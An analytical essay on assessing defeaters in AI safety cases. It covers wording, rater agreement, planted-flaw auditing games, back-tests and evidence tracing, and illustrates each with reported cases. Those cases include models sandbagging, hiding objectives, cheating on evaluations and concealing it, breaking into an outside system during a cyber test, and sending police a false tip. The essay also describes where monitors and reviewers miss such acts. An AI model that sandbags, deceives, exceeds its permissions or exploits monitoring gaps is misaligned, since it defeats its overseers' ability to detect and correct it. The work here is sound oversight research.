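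The paper does suggest a way to make the decision-maker accountable for the doubts. The decision-maker signs a statement that they understand enough to make the decision, records what they have not understood and whether it matters, and notes any remaining unease. The authors devised tests of whether a signatory understands, but haven't yet tried them on anyone. Even so, a manager who signed with a defeater still open could not later claim not to have been told about it.

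## Can an assessor tell from the wording whether a defeater could trip?

An assessor can spot some empty defeaters just by reading them. Suppose the developer in the sabotage example writes, "We will review the model's use if we determine that it has engaged in serious sabotage of internal research." This doesn't describe anything that a person could look for.

### What to check in the text

A usable defeater specifies who would see what, in which records and by what date. In the example, "we" could be the board or one engineer, "internal research" could mean a set of logged experiments or everything the staff do with the model, and there is no date. The assessor can ask the developer for these details. If the developer can't supply them, at least one of the four steps between a false claim and a tripped defeater probably has nobody assigned to it.

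The assessor can then underline every word that two competent people might read differently, such as "serious" and "sabotage." "Engaged in" is less obviously ambiguous, but it leaves open whether a failed attempt counts.

To check how much the defeater covers, the assessor should list the ways the claim could be false, ideally before reading the developer's list, which would influence their own. A model might corrupt training data, choose uninformative experiments, leave out results, plant bugs in code, or behave well only when it suspects a test. A defeater about corrupted data covers one of these five. The count is crude because some kinds of sabotage are much more likely than others, but it quickly shows when a long list of defeaters all guard against the same thing.

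Finally, the text should state who declares the defeater met and what happens next. In the example, the developer makes the declaration, and it could keep its promise to "review" just by holding a meeting.

These checks are better at finding bad defeaters than at confirming good ones, because even a perfectly worded defeater is useless if nobody keeps the logs it mentions.

### How much help is "significant"?

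Developers' published thresholds often use words that need judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) compares the biological weapons thresholds of six members of the forum, an industry body. Five of the six describe the help a model gives as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The brief reports that all six do, but Meta's threshold instead refers to attackers gaining "sufficient" capabilities to succeed, which at least ties it to an outcome. The brief acknowledges that such wording leaves developers to use their own judgement, and that this makes it hard to compare companies' thresholds.

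Under Microsoft's wording, a model's rating could depend on the word "meaningful". A model that gave an expert "some assistance" with a known threat rated medium, while one that gave "meaningful uplift" with a novel threat rated high. The wording gave no amount of time saved or number of steps completed that an assessor could use to decide whether help with a novel threat was meaningful.

The thresholds also used different baselines. In May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available. Amazon's baseline changes over time, so a dangerous model might appear to add little risk because its competitors had become dangerous too. A fixed year prevents this but, according to the brief, may become too inflexible as the world changes.

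The problem extends beyond biology. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a version of their scoring study with slightly different totals, gave eight of twelve companies 10% or less for stating thresholds as numbers. No company scored above 10% for putting a number on how well its safeguards against misuse must work, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI did better than most with its threshold for self-improving AI, which requires a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Even there, one reader might accept three months as "several" while another might wait for seven.

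Stelling and colleagues point out that they checked whether a policy contained a threshold, not whether the threshold was in the right place. A company could score well with an exact number that no dangerous model would reach.

### The agreement test

Assessors can measure how ambiguous a defeater is by testing it on invented evidence files, each with the logs, reports and reviewers' notes that a real case might produce. In some files the defeater is clearly met, in some it clearly isn't, and others are borderline. Several assessors read the same files separately and decide for each one whether the defeater is met.

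Medicine has used this method on a large scale. *Prolonged grief disorder for ICD-11* describes a World Health Organization study in which 1,738 clinicians from 76 countries applied proposed diagnostic criteria to standard written cases. *The classification of feeding and eating disorders in the ICD-11* describes how one group of experts based the cases on real patients and a second, independent group confirmed the diagnoses. A test of defeaters also needs a second group, because a developer that wrote all the files could make the borderline ones easy.

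Suppose two assessors read 30 files, ten of each kind. They agree on all 20 clear files. Of the ten borderline files, both assessors mark three as "met" and two as "not met". The first assessor alone marks four as "met", and the second alone marks one. They therefore agree on 25 of the 30 files, or 83%.

Some of that agreement could be luck. The first assessor said "met" 17 times and the second 14 times. If they had scattered those answers at random, they would have been expected to agree on this share of the files:

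$$p_e=\frac{17}{30}\times\frac{14}{30}+\frac{13}{30}\times\frac{16}{30}\approx0.496.$$

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could have been. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.833-0.496}{1-0.496}\approx0.67.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.67 counts as "substantial" on a common scale by Landis and Koch, which *Implications of Inter-Rater Agreement on a Student Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2010) reproduces.

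That verdict is too favorable. On the ten borderline files, the assessors agreed half the time, chance would have produced 46%, and kappa is 0.07. The easy files raised the overall figure, and adding 80 more would raise it to 0.91 with no change to the defeater. An assessor should ask for separate results on the borderline files, and for more than ten of them, because one changed answer makes a big difference in a set that small.

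Kappa can also understate agreement. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items but had a kappa of 0.00, because nearly every item received the same score and chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. The same problem arose in *SpecEval* (2025), where people judged whether AI models' answers followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, because most of the answers did. It would also arise with a set of files in which the defeater is rarely met.

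Low agreement is informative because everyone has the same evidence. In a real dispute, one side may know something the other doesn't, but here people disagree only because they read the wording differently or somebody was careless. Asking them for their reasons usually shows which. The test also takes place before anybody has a product to defend. It might have shown OpenAI that its rule on misalignment safeguards was ambiguous before a watchdog accused it of breaking the rule over GPT-5.3-Codex.

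In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on the same OpenAI rules, with three AI models as judges. Their agreement on 5,000 answers was 0.42 by Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two judges. One answer gave a parent a home-school science curriculum that, at the parent's request, left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained nothing false, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged it noncompliant because leaving out established theories made it less factual.

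A defeater should state whether omissions count, because otherwise it would be unclear whether a model trips it by reporting only the favourable results of an experiment. Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the rules rather than mistakes. But they had designed the questions to set one value against another, so the judges would probably disagree less about everyday cases.

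The pass mark for agreement between raters should be set before the test. *VeeReview* (2026), which studies code written by AI agents, required a kappa of at least 0.61 and reports that its raters reached 0.154. Without a preset threshold, the researchers could have called the result preliminary and carried on. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, revised their scores until few disagreements remained. That is a reasonable way to produce a fair score, but it removes the disagreements that an agreement test is meant to measure.

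Disagreement between assessors can also show what to repair. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two people scored companies' security controls and gave the same score in 60% of cases. They disagreed mostly where a document described a control but there was no separate evidence to inspect. For example, a team might write that it scans its code for flaws but provide nothing to show that a failed scan blocks a release. A defeater that names a particular log or report should cause fewer of these disagreements.

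High agreement doesn't make a defeater good, because assessors could all agree on how to apply one that would never trip, such as one that requires a signed confession from the model. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) also cautions that reviewers who agree may all be applying the wrong rule. The test does provide a rough figure for the judging step in the calculation of detection power, which is how often honest assessors recognise a file that is clearly over the threshold. If the developer's own decision-makers also take the test, the assessor can see whether they read the wording more strictly than outsiders do.

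### Defeater cards

Gohar and colleagues proposed defeater cards in June 2026. Each card is a form for describing one defeater. The right-hand column here shows an invented entry for the sabotage claim.

| Part | Fields | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag, type, version, date, status | Weak evidence; version 1; open |
| What | Claim or evidence affected, description, source | The automated grader passes reports that omit bad results; a reviewer noticed |
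| Why | Rationale, assumptions, severity | The claim assumes that the grader sees the raw results; high |
| Who | People's expertise, automated tools | Two safety researchers; one AI grader |
| When | Trigger, frequency, phase | Result files too long for the grader; 5% of tasks; internal use |
| Where | Component, operating context | Grader; research without a human present |
| How | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability, limitations, remaining risk | Monthly check by hand; subtle omissions may get through |
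| Comments | Notes | Reviewers disagree about severity |

Gohar and colleagues complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". A card for one of those would be hard to fill in. Their own example is a drone that switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it because its sensors disagree. The card gives the conditions (glare near the horizon or partial cloud) and the frequency (15% of 100 test missions).

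The detail also lets readers spot mistakes. The same card reports that the drone's evasive manoeuvres came more than 1.5 seconds late and that this broke a two-second limit. This is puzzling as it stands, and readers could not question it without the numbers.

The cards let a developer describe its response under "How", but they have no field for who declares the defeater met or by what date. They are more useful to engineers who want to resolve a doubt than to outsiders who want to hold a company to a promise. An assessor could easily add the missing fields.

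There is little evidence for the cards so far. Gohar and colleagues drew 16 criteria from 46 papers, worked through two examples (the drone and a molecular device), and published 12 more cards from seven systems. They have not yet studied how other people use the cards.

Psychology offers some indirect evidence that a detailed form helps. Researchers there often register their plans before collecting data, so that they can't adjust the analysis to suit the result. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared 53 plans written on a 26-question form with 53 written on a much looser one. It scored how far each plan ruled out 29 kinds of convenient choice, such as deciding later which outliers to drop. Plans on the detailed form were more restrictive, but neither form ruled out every such choice.

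The form may not fully explain this result, because the researchers who used it were competing for $1,000 prizes and had to pass a check for completeness. More worryingly, two people reading the same plan agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained. Assessors may therefore want to check that everyone agrees on what a claim is before they ask what would defeat it.

### Limits tied to claims

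Engineers of self-driving vehicles have a stricter format. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires *safety performance indicators*. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, explains that each indicator has a measurement and a limit, and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement breaks the limit, the claim is false.

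A measurement needs a limit to count as an indicator. Koopman's example is a camera that misses 1% of objects, which may or may not be good enough, depending on the other sensors. By the same standard, the finding that awareness of a test affected something Claude Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of audit transcripts is only a measurement. Anthropic could have made it an indicator by stating a limit and the claim that would no longer hold if the limit were crossed.

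The limit also has to suit the claim. If a manufacturer claims at most one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident doesn't show that the claim is false, and an assessor has to check the whole fleet's record. One confirmed act of sabotage disproves "this model does not sabotage research" but doesn't necessarily disprove "this model sabotages fewer than one task in 10,000". A developer can quietly replace the first claim with the second by writing a defeater that requires several incidents.

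*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that the format can fail because a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, and because a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. UL 4600 also requires developers to have some indicators that warn of harm before it happens, rather than relying solely on ones that record it afterwards. For sabotage, a confirmed act would be a late indicator, and a growing share of unlogged research would be an early one.

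Ratiu and colleagues' most useful idea is to monitor the indicators themselves. If a serious loss occurs and no indicator gave warning, the whole set has failed and needs revision. An AI developer could likewise state that if anyone confirms sabotage that tripped none of the stated defeaters, the list of defeaters is inadequate and the developer must reopen the safety case. Applying this rule takes little judgement, and it covers kinds of sabotage that nobody thought of, but it works only after sabotage has happened. Ratiu and colleagues call their work an initial step and have yet to validate it in practice.

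### Safety cases that update themselves

An ordinary safety case can go out of date once the system is in use, and people have to revise it by hand. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) explains that dynamic safety cases connect the argument to monitors that keep checking it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes linking the checks made during design to those made in use, so that the argument changes along with the system.

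Connecting a defeater to live data makes its wording more precise, because a program can't monitor "serious sabotage". The author has to choose a measurement, a limit and a period. But, as *CUBICS* (2026) objects, most such monitors report only whether a limit has been broken, not how confident anyone should be.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, try to supply that. They divide opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After $r$ good observations and $s$ bad ones, these are

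$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

In one example, software for detecting traffic cones finds 2,334 cones and misses 106, so belief that it works is about 0.956. In use, confidence in that claim rises gradually while no limit is broken and drops immediately when one is. This asymmetry is a deliberate safety choice that a strict Bayesian calculation would not produce.

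The method could make matters worse if applied carelessly to sabotage. After 98 observations with no violation, it assigns a belief of 98/100 to "no violations", whether the monitor catches nearly all sabotage or nearly none. Herd and colleagues could count their software's misses because they tested it in a simulator, where the position of every cone was known. Nobody has a list of a model's hidden acts of sabotage to compare with the monitor's alarms. The method lets its user add uncertainty for doubts about the data, but somebody has to decide how much.

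### One defeater, rewritten three times

The vague defeater about "serious sabotage" can be improved in stages. A first rewrite names something visible:

> The claim fails if a reviewer finds that the model left out, changed or invented a result in a report on safety research.

A reviewer can now compare a report with the raw results without deciding what the model intended or how serious its behavior was, though there may be no reviewer to do this. But honest mistakes now count, so there will be more false alarms. Sabotage that never reaches a report, such as choosing a useless experiment, no longer counts.

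The second rewrite supplies people, records and dates:

> Each month, two reviewers from outside the research team draw 200 safety research tasks at random from the complete logs and compare each report with the raw results. The claim fails if, in two or more reports, the model left out, changed or invented a result and this reversed the conclusion.

An assessor can now estimate how likely the defeater is to trip. If the model doctors 1% of its reports in this way and the reviewers recognise every case, the chance is about 60% in a given month. If they recognise half, it is 26%. If the model doctors only one report in 1,000, the chance is below 2% even with perfect reviewers. The developer can no longer use a vague word to deny that the defeater has tripped, but the defeater is narrower again, because it now allows one doctored report and any number of reports that exaggerate a result without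 reversing it.

The third rewrite keeps that text and adds who decides and what follows:

> The reviewers declare the result and publish it within seven days. If the claim fails, the model does no more safety research until an outside assessor accepts a revised argument. If the logs are incomplete or the reviewers disagree, the claim fails.

Under this version, the developer no longer makes the declaration, and missing evidence counts against the developer. This is also the version a developer is least likely to sign, because a logging fault could halt its research. The reviewers would also come under pressure, because so much would depend on their answer. Even with this much detail, the defeater covers only one kind of sabotage.

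### The price of exact wording

A critic could reasonably say that the rewrites made the defeater worse. The vague original nominally covered every kind of sabotage. With the final version, the developer knows exactly what to fix, so it might train the model to write complete reports without changing its other behavior. The model might also learn the rule if the published text ends up in its training data. Drawing the tasks at random helps, since neither the developer nor the model knows which reports the reviewers will read, but it doesn't address sabotage outside the reports.

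Exact limits can be disputed too. In one *DMAIC-Bench* case, a rule required a score of five and the score was 4.82. Two of the three expert reviewers thought the shortfall was too small to block the analysis, and the third left the question open.

Still, exact wording lets outsiders see when a company abandons a commitment. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version removed them. xAI's Grok 4 exceeds the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. If the draft had referred only to "significant" abilities, nobody could have compared the model against it.

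A developer can get much of both benefits by pairing exact defeaters with a broad one that outsiders judge. The broad one might read: "The claim also fails if two of three outside assessors conclude that the evidence no longer supports it." As an invented example, suppose the exact defeaters catch half of all false claims and the outsiders catch 40% of the rest. Together they catch 70%. If the exact defeaters raise a false alarm 1% of the time and the outsiders raise one in 3% of the remaining cases, the combined false alarm rate is about 4%.

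Assessors would probably often disagree about whether the broad defeater had tripped, which is tolerable as long as the text specifies beforehand what happens when they do. Tripping either the broad defeater or an exact limit must also be enough on its own. Otherwise the developer could answer a worried panel by pointing out that no exact limit had been broken, and the broad defeater would add nothing.

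Who the assessors are and what they may see matter at least as much as the wording. A developer could appoint three sympathetic assessors, or redact the important parts of the report it gives to assessors. Assessors who read a redacted report might honestly conclude that they can't tell whether the evidence supports the claim, so the defeater should state whether that answer counts as a failure.

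## How could an assessor test whether a defeating condition would be noticed?

A developer that signs the strictest version of the defeater about doctored research reports could still miss a model that doctors them, because its logs might have gaps or its reviewers might not recognise what they are reading. An assessor can't detect these problems from the defeater's wording. The assessor has to plant doctored reports and see whether the developer finds them, or examine how the developer handled real cases. Both tests require access to models, records and staff.

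### Planting a flaw

In a planted-condition test, one team trains a known flaw into a copy of a model. A second team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, looks for it with the developer's usual methods. The share of planted flaws that this team finds is an estimate of detection power for flaws of that kind. It doesn't include the chance that the condition arises or the chance that managers declare it. Such tests also produce confirmed examples of bad behaviour, which Souly and colleagues lacked when they tuned their sabotage grader.

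Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test like this in 2025 with a single model. They trained it to exploit errors in reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training, and to keep this objective hidden. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams also had no models without a hidden objective to examine, so the test couldn't measure how often they would have reported one that wasn't there.

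Investigators did much worse in a UK AI Security Institute study that included innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people can detect sandbagging, which here means doing worse on tests of ability than a model could. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged and three were innocent, though two of the innocent models had odd habits such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to tell which were sandbagging.

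They classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one underperformer but missed the other, Cedar. They also wrongly flagged the three models that were not underperforming. They concluded in their report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on one correct demonstration of a test question, and the team identified it as an underperformer. They also correctly cleared one model. But they lost confidence in their evidence against the other underperformer, so they finished with two correct classifications out of five. They had run out of time to try the same training on the task where that model underperformed, and Taylor and colleagues later found that the training would probably have worked.

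In each phase, the team caught one of the two underperformers. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The false alarms are still informative, because managers will soon stop listening to a team that flags nearly every model, even if it catches some underperformers.

Automated investigators make larger tests practical. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times, making ten guesses about what was wrong at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58% with the best of the added tools.

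The agent's success varied greatly with the behaviour. Using chat alone, it found a planted behaviour to do with animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but found excessive deference to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, it found the deference in 41 and the animal welfare behaviour in only 37. A developer using either method would often miss some behaviours, and an average success rate wouldn't show which ones.

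Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can turn up good evidence by itself and still not help the investigator, who may seldom use it or be unable to tell its useful output from noise. A success rate for a developer's monitoring software therefore doesn't show that its staff would notice a defeating condition. The assessor needs to test the software and the staff together.

Investigators in these games also have an unfair advantage because they know there may be something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues told their agent to look for a planted behaviour, but reviewers doing routine monitoring get no such instruction. A more realistic test would place a flawed model among ordinary ones, with a senior person's consent but without warning the people on duty. The test would have to run in a sealed environment, because a model trained to misbehave is itself a hazard.

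The main cost is the number of flaws. To show with 95% confidence that a team finds at least 90% of them, the assessor would need it to find 29 out of 29, because

$$0.9^{29}\approx0.047.$$

If the team finds all five flaws, the assessor can conclude only that its success rate is probably above 55%. The flaws also have to differ from one another, or a test with 29 of them will measure the same ability 29 times. The UK game took 240 person-hours for five models. At that pace, 29 models would take about 1,400 person-hours, not counting the work of making the models.

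A quicker test, taking days rather than months, is to plant records instead of a flawed model. The assessor could put ten doctored research reports into the logs and count how many the reviewers catch. If the managers don't know about the exercise either, it also tests whether they declare what the reviewers found, though the assessor would have to step in before anyone announced it to the public. The test can't show whether real sabotage would leave a record, and a forged report may be easier to spot than one a model wrote itself.

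### Back-testing on a real break-in

In a back-test, the assessor applies a defeater to past models and known incidents to see whether and when it would have been triggered. This takes little effort if the records exist.

The exercise below applies three invented defeaters, none of which Anthropic adopted, to the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. Anthropic published its safety argument for Opus 4.6 in February, six months before it found the break-in. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* includes the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment".

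| Invented defeater: the claim fails if a model… | Does the January incident meet it? | When would it have tripped? |
|---|---|---|
| enters a real outside system without the owner's permission | Yes | August at the earliest |
| *knowingly* enters a real outside system without permission | Probably not | Probably never |
| pursues a goal of its own or evades oversight | Not on the evidence so far | Never, unless new evidence appears |

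The word "knowingly" makes the difference between the first two. Anthropic later examined the model's written reasoning and found that 87% of the passages described the attacks as part of the exercise. Only 1% mentioned that the target might be an unrelated third party. A strict reader could call the attacks reckless, but it would be hard to show that the model knew.

The first defeater covers the incident because it applies regardless of what the model believed. For the same reason, the incident can meet this defeater and still do little to refute the claim that the model had no dangerous goals. The incident counts more against the claim that the model's misalignment was "limited". Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the three it had already disclosed, largely because the model tried several times to abandon the task.

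Even the first defeater would have triggered about seven months late. METR (2026) reviewed a version of the safety argument dated 11 February, so if somebody had read the January transcripts within ten days, they would have found the break-in before that version was finished.

Ten days is not much to ask, because the search can be quick. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic started reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days before, and it came across the January case while gathering transcripts for METR. An assessor shouldn't credit Anthropic's routine monitoring with any of these discoveries, because without OpenAI's disclosure and METR's request, the first defeater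 might still not have been triggered.

In a smaller incident, during a test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, 83 days later. The company had told the model not to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A defeater about disobeying instructions might therefore not have applied, but one about deceiving people outside the company would have.

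Assessors can back-test monitoring tools in the same way. Anthropic ran several on the transcripts of the three break-ins it had found in July:

| Monitor | Break-ins it would have caught |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment | All three |
| Cybersecurity classifiers from a released model | All three |
| Classifier for autonomous coding | Two |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Two |

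The top row is the least informative, since Anthropic built those monitors in response to the break-ins. The cybersecurity classifiers already existed, but they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each transcript. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they would flag so much legitimate work. The bottom row is the most troubling, because the only break-in those monitors missed was Claude Mythos 5's, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the three.

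Back-tests tend to overstate detection power, because they can use only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. All four break-ins also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so a defeater that catches all of them has passed only one kind of test. And anyone who writes a defeater after an incident can make it fit that incident. The assessor should use the wording that the developer had in place beforehand or, if there was none, have somebody who doesn't know the details write it. They should also apply the defeater to uneventful months to see how often it would have raised a false alarm.

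### Tracing the evidence

Planted flaws and old incidents show whether people notice the evidence that reaches them. An assessor also needs to know what evidence they never receive, and can find out by tracing it from where the model works to the person who is supposed to read about it. This means checking whether the developer logs the model's work, how long it keeps the logs, whether anyone outside the product team looks at them, and whether the assessor can see them without redactions.

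METR faced a version of this problem when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. It could test the model and read its reasoning, but both would have been misleading if, for example, OpenAI had trained the model to hide its thoughts. Only OpenAI knew whether it had done so, so METR gave the company an "assurance checklist" to answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

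Sato, who works at METR, explained that METR redacted the checklist's exact wording and some of its details from the published evaluation, so the public can't judge how much the answers were worth. But that November METR published a summary of the assurances it had received about a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The left-hand column below lists some of them, and the right-hand column lists records that an assessor could ask for in each case.

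| OpenAI's assurance | Records that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| It put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Training settings, and logs of what the automated graders could see |
| It knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's main results | All internal test results, including those from abandoned tests |
| It has shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically | Notes from the internal teams that get the most out of the model |
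| It doesn't rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | Usage logs from the safety and evaluation teams |
| The model performs no security-critical functions without some human oversight | Access permissions and approval records |

METR says it did not independently verify these statements and assumed they were true. Asking for them is still better than not asking, because a company that signs a specific false statement takes a bigger risk than one that stays silent, and the list shows everyone else which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

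But a sincere answer can be wrong. In 2026, Anthropic found that several faulty settings had caused it to accidentally train on a model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries hard to avoid such training, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. Before that discovery, an honest employee could have assured an assessor that no such training had happened, and only the training records would have shown otherwise.

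The assurance about contradictory evidence has a similar gap, because it covers only evidence the company knows about. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted safety argument for Opus 4.6, along with other materials, but it couldn't tell METR about a January break-in that it hadn't yet found.

An assessor can look for gaps like that by starting from a list of every place where the model runs, instead of from the logs the developer offers. By August 2026 Anthropic was monitoring its internal coding agents, but it admitted that this monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such a list would have shown the gap before anyone knew about a break-in.

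Human reviewers can also dismiss a valid warning. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms. An assessor should therefore ask for a sample of dismissed flags as well as the confirmed ones.

The assessor should also check exactly what the developer tested. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publication to clarify that testers had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system rather than the whole system. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but anyone who relied on the original wording could have overestimated the protection.

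METR has since had access to more evidence. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 rehearsal, it followed up similar assurances with written questions and interviews with employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's agreement to investigate the four break-ins goes further, covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information. The investigation will last at least eight weeks, which gives an idea of the effort involved.

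Access doesn't guarantee that the public will hear the result. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Before starting, an assessor therefore also needs to know whether they may announce that a defeating condition has been met.

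### Will the answer arrive in time?

Even with complete logs and honest reviewers, a defeater may need more evidence than the developer can collect before it makes its decision. Take the rewritten defeater in the sabotage example, which trips if reviewers find two doctored reports in a monthly sample of 200. If the chance of tripping in any one month is $q$, the chance of tripping within $m$ months is

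$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

| Reports doctored | Share the reviewers recognise | Chance of tripping in one month | Months for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | All | 60% | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | Half | 26% | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 1.7% | 131 |

If the developer has to decide next month whether to give the model more of its safety research, only the 60% figure is useful, and that figure assumes perfect reviewers. Many models stay current for less than eight months, and 131 months is almost 11 years.

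The developer could check more reports. If the model doctors 1 in 100 and the reviewers recognise half of those, a 90% chance of tripping the condition within a month requires checking about 780 reports instead of 200. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on every report, the monthly work rises from 200 hours to 780. That is a lot of expert time, but it would cost little compared with training a frontier model. If the model doctors only 1 report in 1,000, checking enough reports becomes impractical, and the developer would do better to look for a different sign of sabotage.

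The assessor should work backwards from the date of the decision. For a release on 1 June, if exporting the logs takes a week, reviewing them takes two weeks and the reviewers have another week to publish, nothing the model does after about 4 May can affect the release. For a new model, that may leave only a few weeks of internal use to sample.

It also helps to try a measurement on a current model before relying on it. METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400.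 METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A developer that had set a defeater at 40 hours could have determined whether it was met by choosing how to count the cheating. A trial run would have exposed this problem before anything depended on the result.

### Flaws that nobody planted

All these tests use flaws that somebody already knows about, and it is unclear how far their results apply to a flaw that develops by itself. In *AuditBench*, how easy a behaviour was to find depended on how the researchers had trained it in. The agent with the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when they had used documents that described the behaviour, but the same tool helped much less when they had used examples of it. Nobody knows which of these two cases a natural flaw would resemble.

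Natural flaws could be easier to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons its way to underperforming might reveal this in its reasoning, although it might also adapt to the investigators. I am more worried that a team can plant only the flaws it has thought of, and those are the ones its investigators are most likely to look for.

Developers can make the planted flaws more natural. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models Anthropic tested did so. The flaw came from real defects in training, so it is probably closer to the flaws an assessor should worry about. But Anthropic knew about the flaw and didn't ask a separate team to find it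 blind.

Evaluation awareness makes a clean result from any of these experiments weaker evidence, and it can make a bad result hard to interpret too. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the break-ins, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so the experiment can't show what they would do if they believed it was real.

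GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR found this somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour, which suggested that the company would also catch something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, since it might have learned to hide them. The second argument is stronger than the first, because catching a model that misbehaves openly is only weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a careful one. METR adds that ordinary tests before release can't settle the matter, which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

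### A procedure for one defeater

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so an assessor who finds a serious fault early can send the defeater back without doing the rest.

1. **Fix the text and the deadline.** Copy the defeater exactly as the developer published it, and write down which decision it should affect and when. Run the agreement test. If honest assessors can't agree on the borderline files, return the defeater for rewording.
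2. **List where the model works.** Include internal use, training and tests run by outside partners. Mark which of these the developer logs, and estimate how much of the relevant work goes unlogged.
3. **Follow the records.** In each logged setting, trace one record to the person who is supposed to read it. Check how long the developer keeps the logs, who outside the product team sees them and whether the assessor can have an unredacted copy. Ask for signed assurances about anything that remains out of sight, and label them unverified until a record confirms them.
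4. **Back-test.** Apply the defeater to past incidents and to some uneventful months. For each incident, note the date on which it would have tripped and whether routine monitoring or luck brought the incident to light.
5. **Calculate the power and the delay.** Choose the lowest rate of misbehaviour that would matter. Work out the chance that the defeater trips at that rate before the deadline. If the chance is too low, the developer has to check more work, find a better sign or postpone the decision.
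6. **Plant records, then flaws.** Set the pass mark in advance and include innocent models. Leave the investigation to the people who would normally do it, with their normal tools and hours. Report how many flaws they found, how many innocent models they accused and how long they took.
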